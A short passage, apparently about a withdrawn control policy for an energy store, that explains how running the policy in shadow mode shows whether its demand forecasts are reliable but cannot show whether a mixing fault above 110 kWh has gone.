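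After withdrawal, the policy can keep computing fills that nobody carries out. Comparing its forecasts with demand will show when they are reliable again, but not whether the mixing fault has gone, because that fault appears only when someone fills the store above 110 kWh.
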